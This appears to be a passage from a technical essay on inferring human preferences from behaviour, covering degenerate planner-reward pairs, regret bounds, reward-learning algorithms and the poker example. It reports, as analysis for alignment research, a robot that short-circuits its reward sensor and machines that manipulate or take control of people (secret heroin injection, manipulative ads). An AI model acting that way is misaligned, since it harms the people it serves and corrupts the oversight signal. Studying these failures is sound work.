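| Negated intended reward, −R | tea, coffee, coffee | 0 | 3 |
| Zero reward, 0 | anything | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

Under the intended reward, the machine corrects the person's evening mistake. Under R_π, it repeats the person's habits, including the evening mistake. Under −R_π, it does the opposite of everything the person does, so it happens to get the evening right. The opposite is a single choice only because there are two drinks. If the kitchen also had juice, −R_π would score juice as highly as the drink the person usually refuses, and the machine could serve either.

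The zero reward gives the machine no guidance because every menu scores zero, so its choice depends on how its program breaks ties. A program that takes the first option on its list would serve coffee all day if coffee came first, for a value of 1, or tea all day if tea came first, for a value of 2. If the engineers added anything else to the objective, that addition alone would determine the choice. For example, with a penalty of 0.001 for boiling the kettle, the machine would serve nothing.

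An engineer can spot a zero reward by checking whether its values differ, and the person would soon notice a machine acting on −R_π. R_π is harder to catch because the machine's choices look normal.

The machine's regret is separate from the person's regret within each account. Of the three standard degenerate pairs, only the negated greedy pair gives the person any regret. In that pair, the person collects −1 at each step when the other drink would have given 0, so the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1 a step. A footnote in Armstrong and Mindermann gives this regret as −1, which is the reward collected. Regret can't be negative under their definition. The error doesn't affect their argument, which only requires the regret to be the same at every step.

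### Picking one reward or averaging over several

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with observed behaviour to give each possible reward a probability. A machine can then act on the most probable reward, or weight every reward by its probability and maximise the average.

Suppose the weights, perhaps based on description length, are 0.5 on the zero reward, 0.3 on R and 0.2 on −R. A machine that picks the single most probable reward gets zero and no guidance. A machine that averages gets

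0.5 × 0 + 0.3 R − 0.2 R = 0.1 R.

Multiplying R by 0.1 doesn't change how it ranks the drinks, so the averaging machine still serves tea in the evening. But it will go to much less trouble for anything. Suppose the tea has run out and fetching more carries a penalty of 0.2. Under R, evening tea is worth 1, so the trip gains 0.8. Under the average, the tea is worth only 0.1, so the trip loses 0.1 and the machine stays at home. It will pursue something worth 1 under R only if the penalty is less than the weight on R minus the weight on −R. If those weights are equal, averaging also gives the empty answer, a reward of zero everywhere.

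The policy-following reward, R_π, affects an average differently from the zero reward because it assigns higher values to some actions than to others. With weights of 0.5 on zero, 0.3 on R_π and 0.2 on R, evening coffee is worth 0.3 and evening tea 0.2, so the averaging machine chooses coffee and repeats the person's mistake.

These sums assume that the rewards share a scale, so that a value of 1 means the same amount in each. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict every reward to values between −1 and 1, and call rescaling unproblematic because it leaves the order of preference unchanged. This holds for a single reward, but rescaling one of the rewards in an average can change the order the average gives. If we double −R in the example, the average becomes 0.3 R − 0.4 R = −0.1 R, and the machine gets every drink wrong. Behaviour can't reveal which scale is right, and neither can the limits, since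 both R and half of R fall within them.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use a common scale to compare a person's values with a machine's. One of their models assumes that 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best. Another rescales every value function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The zero reward gives every outcome the same value, so it can't be rescaled this way. This scaling therefore excludes it by definition, without any evidence about the person.

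*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses machines that commit to one inferred goal. In its model, several goals are equally likely to be the true one. A machine with the right goal loses nothing, and one with the wrong goal loses an amount between a known minimum and maximum. The average regret therefore lies between the chance of error times the minimum and the chance of error times the maximum. In the drinks example, a machine that acts on −R when R is true loses 3 a day. If R and −R are equally likely, a machine that commits to either loses 1.5 a day on average, and observing the person further can't reduce the chance of error.

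### How bad the worst case is

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask whether a machine that doesn't know the person's reward could choose a policy that limits the damage. They take their answer from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines with unreliable reward signals. One of their examples is a house robot that steps into the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and reads the maximum reward from then on. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's imperfect behaviour takes the place of the faulty signal. For any policy π the machine might follow,

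max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

The left side is the machine's regret under whichever reward is worst for it. The right side is half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Let M be the most that any policy could collect under a reward R, m the least, and G what the machine collects. Its regret under R is M − G. The evidence is the same under −R, so the machine behaves the same way and collects −G. The best policy under −R collects −m, so the machine's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

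In the drinks example, suppose each drink's value can be anything from 0 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 3 a day. A machine that tosses a coin for each drink has an expected regret of at most 1.5, which is the lowest worst case that the bound allows. A machine that always serves the same menu can have the full regret of 3, because some reward gives 0 to every drink on that menu and 1 to every alternative. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example in which the true reward might favour either of two states. No policy can do better than alternating between them, which loses half the attainable value in both cases.

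The bound shows only that the machine's policy would be bad under some reward. That reward may be unlikely, and the machine need not lose half of what it could have achieved. The bound applies even to a machine that serves exactly what the person wants, since that machine would do terribly if the person wanted the opposite. It is also a poor guide to choosing a policy, because anyone who cared only about the worst case would choose drinks by coin toss. In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the half that this theorem guarantees.

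Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. They therefore prove another result with much stronger assumptions. Suppose the signal might be wrong in ten situations but is actually wrong in at most two, and most of the ten offer a decent reward. The machine can move freely between them, and it averages over every world it considers possible. After trying them all, it settles in the situation with the highest expected true reward. But in another possible world with the same readings, that situation is worth only 0.1 while another is worth 1. The machine would behave the same way there and lose 0.9 at every step in the long run. The result requires the machine's beliefs to favour one situation after it has explored them all, which is true of almost any set of beliefs.

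Positive results depend on limiting how wrong the evidence can be. Everitt and colleagues show that if a machine can check the reward of each situation from several others, and at most q of these give false reports, a majority vote among more than 2q reports finds the true reward. They warn that an irrational person probably calls for different assumptions. A vote might fail in that case because one bias can distort every report in the same direction. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for machines that learn from people's comparisons. The machine's regret is bounded as long as the total imperfection of the comparisons stays below a limit the user chooses. Above that limit the proof may fail, and the only remaining guarantee is the trivial one that regret can't exceed the largest possible loss.

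### Rewards that are nearly right

Even if researchers excluded the empty answer, the reward they inferred would probably contain errors. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies reward models whose average squared error is ε. For any learning method, some true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), where C depends on the problem, plus a term for limited data. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore lowers this part of the regret only tenfold. This is a worst-case result for a given amount of data. The number of situations in which the model is wrong may grow with the data, so the result doesn't show that a fixed problem would remain unsolved however much data someone collected.

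The danger is greater for a powerful machine that seeks out the outcome its reward scores highest. Cross and colleagues give the example of two trains approaching a junction, where a machine sets two switches:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value in the machine's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
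| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine's reward is right about three outcomes out of four, but a machine that fully maximises it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong value is enough to allow such a disaster. If some outcomes are perfect and people's values take at least three levels, the reward must be wrong about all the perfect outcomes and one more for this to happen. In a continuous world, some disastrous reward always passes the test, however strict the test is, because a reward can have a very narrow spike at the worst outcome.

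These proofs show that such rewards exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how often training would produce one. They expect the most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be good ones. They considered using a preference for simplicity to estimate the probability, but the answer could be almost anything depending on the programming language chosen. The same difficulty weakens Occam's razor for compatible pairs.

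*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a machine that acts without any information with one that skilfully pursues a meaningless goal. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. If an extremely capable robot instead used an untrained network as its reward function, it would rearrange the world to maximise an arbitrary score, which would probably be catastrophic.

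With a zero reward, all options tie, so the machine does whatever its tie-breaking rule selects, and it is harmless only if that default is harmless. The rule in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's model lists all possible distributions of outcomes in a fixed order and has the machine bring about the first one it can. The machine would use all its knowledge of the world to do this. If the list contained policies instead, it would carry out the first policy without using any knowledge, much like the untrained robot on the floor.

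Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information a reward must contain about people's true preferences to be safe for a highly capable machine to optimise. The limit is the product of two factors. One grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The other is 1 divided by the greatest chance that any particular outcome is attainable, averaged over possible worlds. Suppose the threshold for safety is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The factors are then about 2.3 bits and a million, so the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about people's preferences.

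This result assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same value. They argue that the required information can stay just as large, but they assume that a whole group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad groups. Any exact history of a power grid is very unlikely, but "the lights stay on" is nearly always attainable, so the second factor is close to 1 for that group.

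The theorem also covers only rewards that depend on outcomes. It does not apply to R_π, which scores the actions themselves, and a machine that maximised R_π would just do what the person does. For outcome-based rewards, Marklund and colleagues find that limiting the machine's capability can help. Under a mild condition, however small the nonzero limit on a reward's information, some reward within that limit would let a suitably restrained machine do better than one acting without information.

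### Changing the person's behaviour

A machine may also be able to influence the person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they bought the products, and infers that people really like the products. The policy covers what the person does when manipulated, so the same framework can describe such cases.

A forum post, *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, gives a numerical example in which a machine can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses more heroin if injected and a feast otherwise. One possible reward measures enjoyment that people would endorse as genuine, with the feast worth 1/2 and heroin 0. A "twisted" reward agrees with this one without an injection, but after an injection it measures pleasure, with heroin worth 1 and the feast 1/3.

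| Account of the person | Value if the machine injects | Value if it doesn't | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational, with the twisted reward | 1 | 1/2 | injects |
| Injection forces the choice of heroin, and the person has the twisted reward | 1 | 1/2 | injects |
| Injection forces the choice of heroin, and the person values genuine enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 | doesn't inject |

All three accounts fit the behaviour. The post measures how far an action *overrides* someone's reward by the person's regret after the action. In the last account, an injected person gets 0 when the feast would have given 1/2, so the regret is 1/2. In the other two, the regret is zero, so the injection doesn't count as overriding anything. The post also suggests checking whether the person's behaviour would still respond to a change in their values. A merely incompetent person would act differently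 if they wanted something else, but someone whose reward the machine had overridden would act the same way whatever they wanted, as an indifferent planner does.

This measure can't protect someone if the machine has inferred a degenerate pair. Under the zero reward and R_π, the person has no regret in any situation, so drugging them would never count as overriding. A machine that could affect the world only through the person would also have no reason to prefer one intervention to another. The person follows π in every situation, including those the machine creates, so over a fixed number of steps every intervention gives the same total reward, at 1 a step under R_π, −1 under −R_π and 0 under the zero reward.

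In their Appendix B, Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability on a twisted reward can make overriding worthwhile, because the machine chooses which goal to impose on the person. Suppose a rational person collects 0.6 a step when left alone. The machine could impose an easy goal worth 1 a step under the twisted reward, and the person would still collect 0.597 by their real values. If the machine gives the twisted reward a probability of 1 per cent, overriding is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.597 ≈ 0.601, slightly more than 0.6. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related problem, in which a machine that is still learning its values follows its current ones and can gain by manipulating the process that will give it new ones.

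Inferring the intended reward doesn't remove the problem if the person is irrational. In the drinks example, the person collects a reward of 2 a day when left alone. A machine that could take over their choices would raise this to 3 by making them drink tea in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them.

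By the regret measure, a machine that leaves people to their mistakes is also overriding their reward, since it could have prevented those mistakes. An earlier post, *Rationality and overriding human preferences*, accepts this on the grounds that a machine that knew our reward and let us keep making mistakes wouldn't be a success. But a machine that declines to interfere then scores the same as one that causes the same loss by manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A reward function could include a value for making one's own choices, but an observer would have to infer that value from behaviour too.

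## Restricting the planner and learning the rest from data

The obvious way to exclude the empty answer is to require that the planner respond to the reward, or that it do better than chance at collecting it. The indifferent planner, p_π, fails the first requirement because it returns the same policy for every reward. It also fails the second, because whatever that policy gains over random choice under one reward, it loses under the opposite reward.

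But a slightly different planner meets both requirements. Call it q:

q(R) = π if R is the zero reward, and the best policy for R otherwise.

The planner q responds to every reward except zero, and does better than chance whenever that is possible. But q(0) = π, so the pair (q, 0) fits the observed behaviour, and the inferred reward is still zero.

The planner q is also perfectly rational, because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. No standard of rationality, however high, can exclude it alone. Its description length hardly counts against it either, since its program is just the program for p_π plus a test for zero reward and a search for the best policy.

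### Adding rules one at a time

A rule that applies to the planner and its reward together works better. The reader of Armstrong's repost who suggested a speed test also suggested that the planner should be much better than random at pursuing the reward it is paired with. No planner can do better than random when every outcome is worth zero, so this rule always excludes the zero reward.

It does not rule out a reward of 1 for morning coffee and 0 for everything else. Under this reward, the person in the drinks example gets the maximum, and someone choosing at random would get half of that on average. The person's tea at noon and coffee in the evening then result only from how the planner breaks ties.

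Adding a rule that one drink must be better than the other at each time of day, always by the same amount, leaves eight possible rewards. The person does better than chance under four of them, including the policy-following reward. If we also require the person to make a mistake somewhere, three of those four remain, with the mistake in the morning, at noon or in the evening. To pick the intended reward, we have to state that evening coffee is the mistake, which the inference was supposed to find out.

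Armstrong expects this to happen in general. He wrote to Kokotajlo that two bits of information would rule out the standard degenerate pairs, but that other pairs almost as degenerate would also fit the new information. When a reader suggested adding clear examples of what people do and don't want, Armstrong replied that this amounted to "hand-crafting" the intended reward. The reader answered that such examples are far less specific than that, because each one rules out many harmful and useless rewards at once, and that further examples would shrink the set that remains.

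The earlier example of a person who makes 1,000 choices between two options shows how far each view is right. If one option is better each time, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rewards. Requiring the person to choose the better option more than half the time removes only about half of them. Requiring the person to be right at least 90 per cent of the time leaves about 2⁴⁶⁵, or one in 2⁵³⁵.

A broad rule can therefore exclude nearly every reward, but singling out one of the remaining rewards takes another 465 bits. The person's behaviour can't provide them, because it is the same under all of these rewards. The policy-following reward passes the 90 per cent rule easily. The intended reward, under which the person makes 100 mistakes, only just passes, and a 91 per cent rule would exclude it.

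Someone also has to decide what it means to be good at pursuing a reward. Another commenter asked what would happen if people's actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine using the better-than-random rule would infer that people wanted that future. The reader who proposed the rule also noticed that it tends to pick out simple intermediate aims.

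Armstrong and Mindermann describe a large space between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity. Despite their result, they hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would allow researchers to infer the rest from enough data.

### Choosing from a short list of biases

One approach is to define a small family of planners and use data to choose among them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They were concerned about people such as a daily smoker who wants to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

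They modelled inconsistency over time with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today counts for more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days counts for more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who plans to wait for the larger sum will therefore change their mind on the thirtieth day. A *naive* planner does not foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* planner does and can avoid the temptation.

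Their examples use simulated walkers looking for somewhere to eat. One heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a route, the program calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, planner type and noise. For the first walker, it inferred that either the noise was very high or the walker was naive. A naive walker must like the café more than the doughnuts, or they would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop.

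In a harder case, a walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 59 per cent that this walker preferred the café. When the model left out inconsistency over time, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise. When 50 people saw the same three routes, 54 per cent of their judgements favoured the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split.

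Every planner in this family chooses actions by the formula for noisy rationality, so a walker who ignores their values can only move at random. This excludes the indifferent planner, which follows one particular route whatever the walker values. The family also excludes the negated pair, because none of its planners prefer worse actions.

The method can only find mistakes that the researchers listed. Applied to our person's evening coffee, it could attribute the choice to taste, to a false belief (perhaps that the coffee was decaffeinated) or to temptation, if coffee is pleasant now but ruins the night's sleep. Temptation would lead to the right advice, which is to drink tea, but the true explanation in the intended pair is habit, which isn't on the list.

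### One planner for many tasks

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data without listing them. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

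Their basic assumption is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, so one planner must account for the behaviour in all of them, although the rewards may differ. They call this assumption strong, because people may have special habits for particular kinds of task. They also keep the planner simple by penalising the size of its parameters.

Assuming a shared planner makes it harder to explain behaviour with the empty answer, but does not exclude that answer. Suppose the person in the drinks example stops liking coffee and drinks tea in the morning from the second week. A planner that ignores the reward can produce this change if it takes the date as input, but not if its only input is the time of day. The assumption therefore helps only if the planner has no access to any difference between the tasks other than the reward, or is too simple to use one.

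The negated pair survives even this, since −p can be shared across tasks just as p can. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those, then keeps the planner fixed and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the planner reproduces the behaviour.
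- Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to rational. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses it to get a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

Known rewards rule out the indifferent planner. If two tasks have the same layout but different rewards, and the person heads for the reward in both, a planner that ignores the reward mispredicts their behaviour in at least one. A planner could still use the reward in the known tasks and ignore it in the others, so the argument requires the same planner to be used across all tasks.

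Algorithm 2 relies on its starting point to avoid an indifferent planner. The planner responds to rewards when training begins, and training changes it to fit the behaviour better. But training minimises errors in predicting actions, plus the penalty on parameters, so an indifferent planner that predicted well would also score well.

### The gridworld results

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated demonstrators in randomly generated gridworlds, which were maps of 14 by 14 squares. Each map contained walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Moves sometimes failed and sent the demonstrator sideways. Rewards could depend on squares but not on actions, so the algorithms could not return the policy-following reward.

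The six types of demonstrator were an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, and an overconfident and an underconfident agent, which misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each type also had a noisy version. The algorithms received 8,000 policies per demonstrator. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 came with known rewards and the other 1,000 were used for testing. Algorithm 2 received no known rewards, but simulated another 7,000 policies of an optimal agent to get its starting point.

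The learned planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates a standard method of finding the best policy. The method repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally with it and measured the percentage of the maximum possible true reward that the resulting plan collected. The table shows these percentages, averaged over the types of demonstrator.

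| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume an optimal person | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (starts near rationality) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Algorithm 2 without the rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
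| Exact planner in place of the network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average. The first row is Algorithm 2 stopped before the joint adjustment, so comparing it with the full algorithm shows how much that step contributes.

The network also loses some reward because it only approximates planning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9 per cent and Algorithm 2 recovered 88.5 per cent. (The paper's text gives 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2, but the full results list that figure for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn.) Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

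The full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. For the noisy ones, the exact planner scored 48.1 per cent, far below both learning algorithms. For the noisy but otherwise rational demonstrator, it scored 8.7 per cent, while Algorithm 1 scored 91.4. The great advantage of an exact planner therefore depends on a correct assumption about noise, without which the planner can be almost useless.

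The row without the rational start appears to show an empty answer in practice. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of moves correctly when the walls changed and the rewards stayed the same. That was the best result of any method, compared with 63.6 per cent for the full Algorithm 2. Yet planning with its inferred rewards collected exactly 2.6 per cent of the possible reward for each of the twelve demonstrators. This suggests that an optimal planner would do almost the same thing with the inferred reward whichever demonstrator it came from.

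The reward may not have been literally empty, since a planner with no information about where the rewards were would probably not have predicted moves so well. The reward may have encoded their locations in a form that only the planner trained alongside it could use. Either way, anyone choosing a method by its predictions would have picked one of the two with the worst rewards.

### Learning directly from known rewards

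A newer method drops the planner altogether. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They reran the gridworld benchmark of Shah and colleagues and report scores near the maximum for every type of demonstrator, and at least as good as Algorithm 1's in every condition. They suspect the method does better because it avoids learning an approximate planner and then working backwards through it.

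They also tried it on a simulated robot arm with much stranger behaviour. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, never touching the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three methods that treat demonstrations as examples to copy scored zero or less.

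In another test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. Copying this motion would not reach the goal, but the motion is very informative because each goal produces a different circle. The new method scored 0.93 on the reaching task, close to the 0.96 achieved with the true rewards. It did much worse when the demonstrations were too noisy to identify the goal.

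Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under some technical conditions, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. Suppose everyone in the training data drinks coffee in the evening out of habit, and half would rather have tea. For a new person with the same habit, the method would value evening coffee and tea equally, which fairly reflects what the observer knows. If three quarters of the people in the data preferred tea, the method would favour tea, but because of their preferences rather than anything the new person did.

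The method has two demanding requirements. The behaviour it is used on must come from the same distribution as the training behaviour, so a person with a new kind of bias could cause it to infer the wrong rewards. Somebody must also know the true rewards in the training tasks. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 situations in each labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labels in each, the score on the circling demonstrations fell from 0.93 to 0.50 for reaching, and from 0.78 to 0.02 for picking up and placing an object.

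In a simulation, the programmer wrote the reward and can label as many situations as necessary. Labels for real people have to come from another source, such as ratings or facial expressions, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to get them. A researcher could also pay people to reach a particular goal and assume that they want the money. This is a plausible assumption about their values, but it does not come from their behaviour.

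### Partial remedies from 2026

Other recent methods restrict the planner more tightly and learn a few of its parameters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes demonstrators who pay more attention to some features of a task than to others. The robot collects a first set of demonstrations and finds the features they left unclear. It then directs the person's attention to those features and asks for a second set. The model uses one reward for both sets but a separate rationality parameter for each feature in each set.

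This can separate a feature the person doesn't care about from one they overlooked, provided the explanation changes what the person notices but not what they value. The researchers tuned the high and low values of the rationality parameters on simulated human feedback, so the values for real people could differ.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows down a set of possible rewards using demonstrations from several people of differing skill, none of them optimal. Extra demonstrators can rule out many candidates. But a limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy can never rule out the zero reward, because nobody falls short under it. A strict ranking of the demonstrations can rule it out, because the zero reward scores them all equally.

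Neither approach has replaced the assumption of rational choice. Both fields in Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey still rely on it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward means something different in each. If the model leaves out something that affected the choice, such as a traveller's false belief or a time constraint, the inferred reward can include its effect.

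Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Learning the planner avoids that risk, but the successful tests by Shah and colleagues and by Schwarzer and colleagues all used simulated demonstrators. They show that a program can learn unknown biases if it has known rewards or a good starting point, but not that real people plan similarly enough from one task to another for this to work on them.

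### Checking a fitted planner and reward

Some degenerate fits are easy to detect. After a program infers a planner and a reward, the researcher can give the planner other rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. An indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward. The planner q passes this check, so the researcher should also replace the fitted reward with a constant and see whether the predictions get worse. For the pair (q, 0), the predictions stay the same because the fitted reward was already constant.

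A stronger check uses tasks that have known rewards and were not in the program's training data. Suppose a researcher pays the person in the drinks example £5 for choosing a particular drink, and varies which drink earns the money. The researcher assumes that the person wants the money more than either drink. The person takes the paid drink in the morning and at noon, but always takes coffee in the evening. The table shows how six fitted pairs would do on all three checks.

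| Fitted pair | Behaviour changes with the reward | Predictions get worse with a constant reward | Predicts the choices in the paid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | no | no | only in the evening |
| Planner q, zero reward | yes | no | except in the evening |
| Greedy planner, policy-following reward | yes | yes | except in the evening |
| Negated intended pair | except in the evening | yes | only in the evening |
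| Intended planner, both evening drinks worth 0 | except in the evening | yes | yes |
| Intended pair | except in the evening | yes | yes |

The paid tasks rule out the indifferent planner only if the researcher treats the payment as part of the reward. If the researcher treats it as part of the situation, like the earlier bribe, an indifferent planner passes. The paid tasks also reveal the evening habit, which the ordinary record of drinks did not. But the last two pairs do equally well on every check, so the researcher still can't tell whether this person would rather have tea in the evening.

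Passing tests on known tasks also does not guarantee good predictions in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under very favourable assumptions. They assume that the system chooses optimally by its own model of the world, that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the original setting, and that the observer can see how much utility the system receives.

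In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the world fit everything the observer has seen but imply opposite choices for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can sometimes rule out a decision in a new setting, but here the observer can't rule out either treatment. A researcher should therefore choose test tasks that resemble the intended use as closely as possible.

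To check for the negated pair, the researcher can repeat the fit with the signs reversed. For Algorithm 2, this means first training the planner to imitate an agent that minimizes reward, then adjusting the planner and the rewards together as before. The first layers of the network used by Shah and colleagues convert the given reward into one for internal use, so reversing a few signs there should negate the whole planner.

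If the reversed fit predicts the behaviour about as well as the original, the starting point, not the data, determined which of the two opposite rewards the fit chose. If it predicts worse, the cause must be the training procedure or limits on which planners the network can represent, because reversing both the planner and the reward always leaves the implied behaviour unchanged. A few tasks with known rewards would show which sign is right, and that sign would hold for every other task in which the person plans the same way.

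## What a person's inner workings and human judgement can add

No test based on choices can show whether someone who drinks coffee every evening out of habit would rather have tea or doesn't care, but evidence from the person's brain might. If something in the brain ranked tea above coffee while habit determined what the person drank, most people would take this as a sign that the person wanted tea.

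### Two programs that make the same call

Armstrong and Mindermann try this idea on a hand of poker, which Armstrong had introduced in a forum post, *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*. Alice is playing Bob and must either call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand). She holds two kings. The five shared cards include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently.

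Alice may want to win money. She may instead want Bob, and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. She can also estimate her chances in two ways, from the cards or from Bob's manner. If she acts rationally on her estimate, her choice depends on both:

| | Goes by the cards and expects to win | Goes by Bob's manner and expects to lose |
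|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | calls | folds |
| Wants Bob to win | folds | calls |

Alice's call has two possible explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each. The first program estimates her chance of winning from her cards and the shared cards, and calls if the chance is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would conclude that she wants money if it is the first, and that she wants Bob if it is the second.

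A single hand shows only a small part of Alice's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she already knew Bob's cards. The two programs also behave differently in other hands, since the second never looks at Alice's cards. But in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong points out that an Alice who wants love could act exactly like a money-lover in every situation. We don't consider her because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being. Only her inner workings could distinguish her from the money-lover.

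Reading the program doesn't by itself exclude the zero reward. The program returns "call", and so does an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. To reject that pair, we have to make an assumption about what counts as wanting, namely that a reward must correspond to something the program uses to choose, such as its comparison between the chance of winning and one half.

### Knowing what the variables mean

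The two programs are easy to interpret because their variables have English names, such as "Bob's behaviour" and "probability of winning". Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the conclusion about Alice holds only if the variables represent what they are named after. Working out what a symbol inside a system refers to is an old difficulty in AI called the *symbol grounding problem*. It is harder with a brain, because a brain has no labels and nobody is sure what its symbols are.

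In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong shows how a different interpretation can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the second program's number falls when Bob looks confident. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she calls when she expects to lose, so she wants Bob to win. But Alice may think Bob is a good bluffer who looks confident when his cards are bad. A low number then means Bob is probably weak, and she is calling to win money. The code and the call are the same in both cases. The estimate based on cards is harder to reinterpret, because it rises whenever Alice's hand gets stronger.

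We could find evidence of what the number means. If Alice's program learns from experience, we can watch how the number changes after Bob reveals his cards. If the number estimates her chances of winning and Bob turned out to have a good hand, it should be lower the next time he behaves the same way. It would also support this interpretation if the number rose whenever Alice had better cards.

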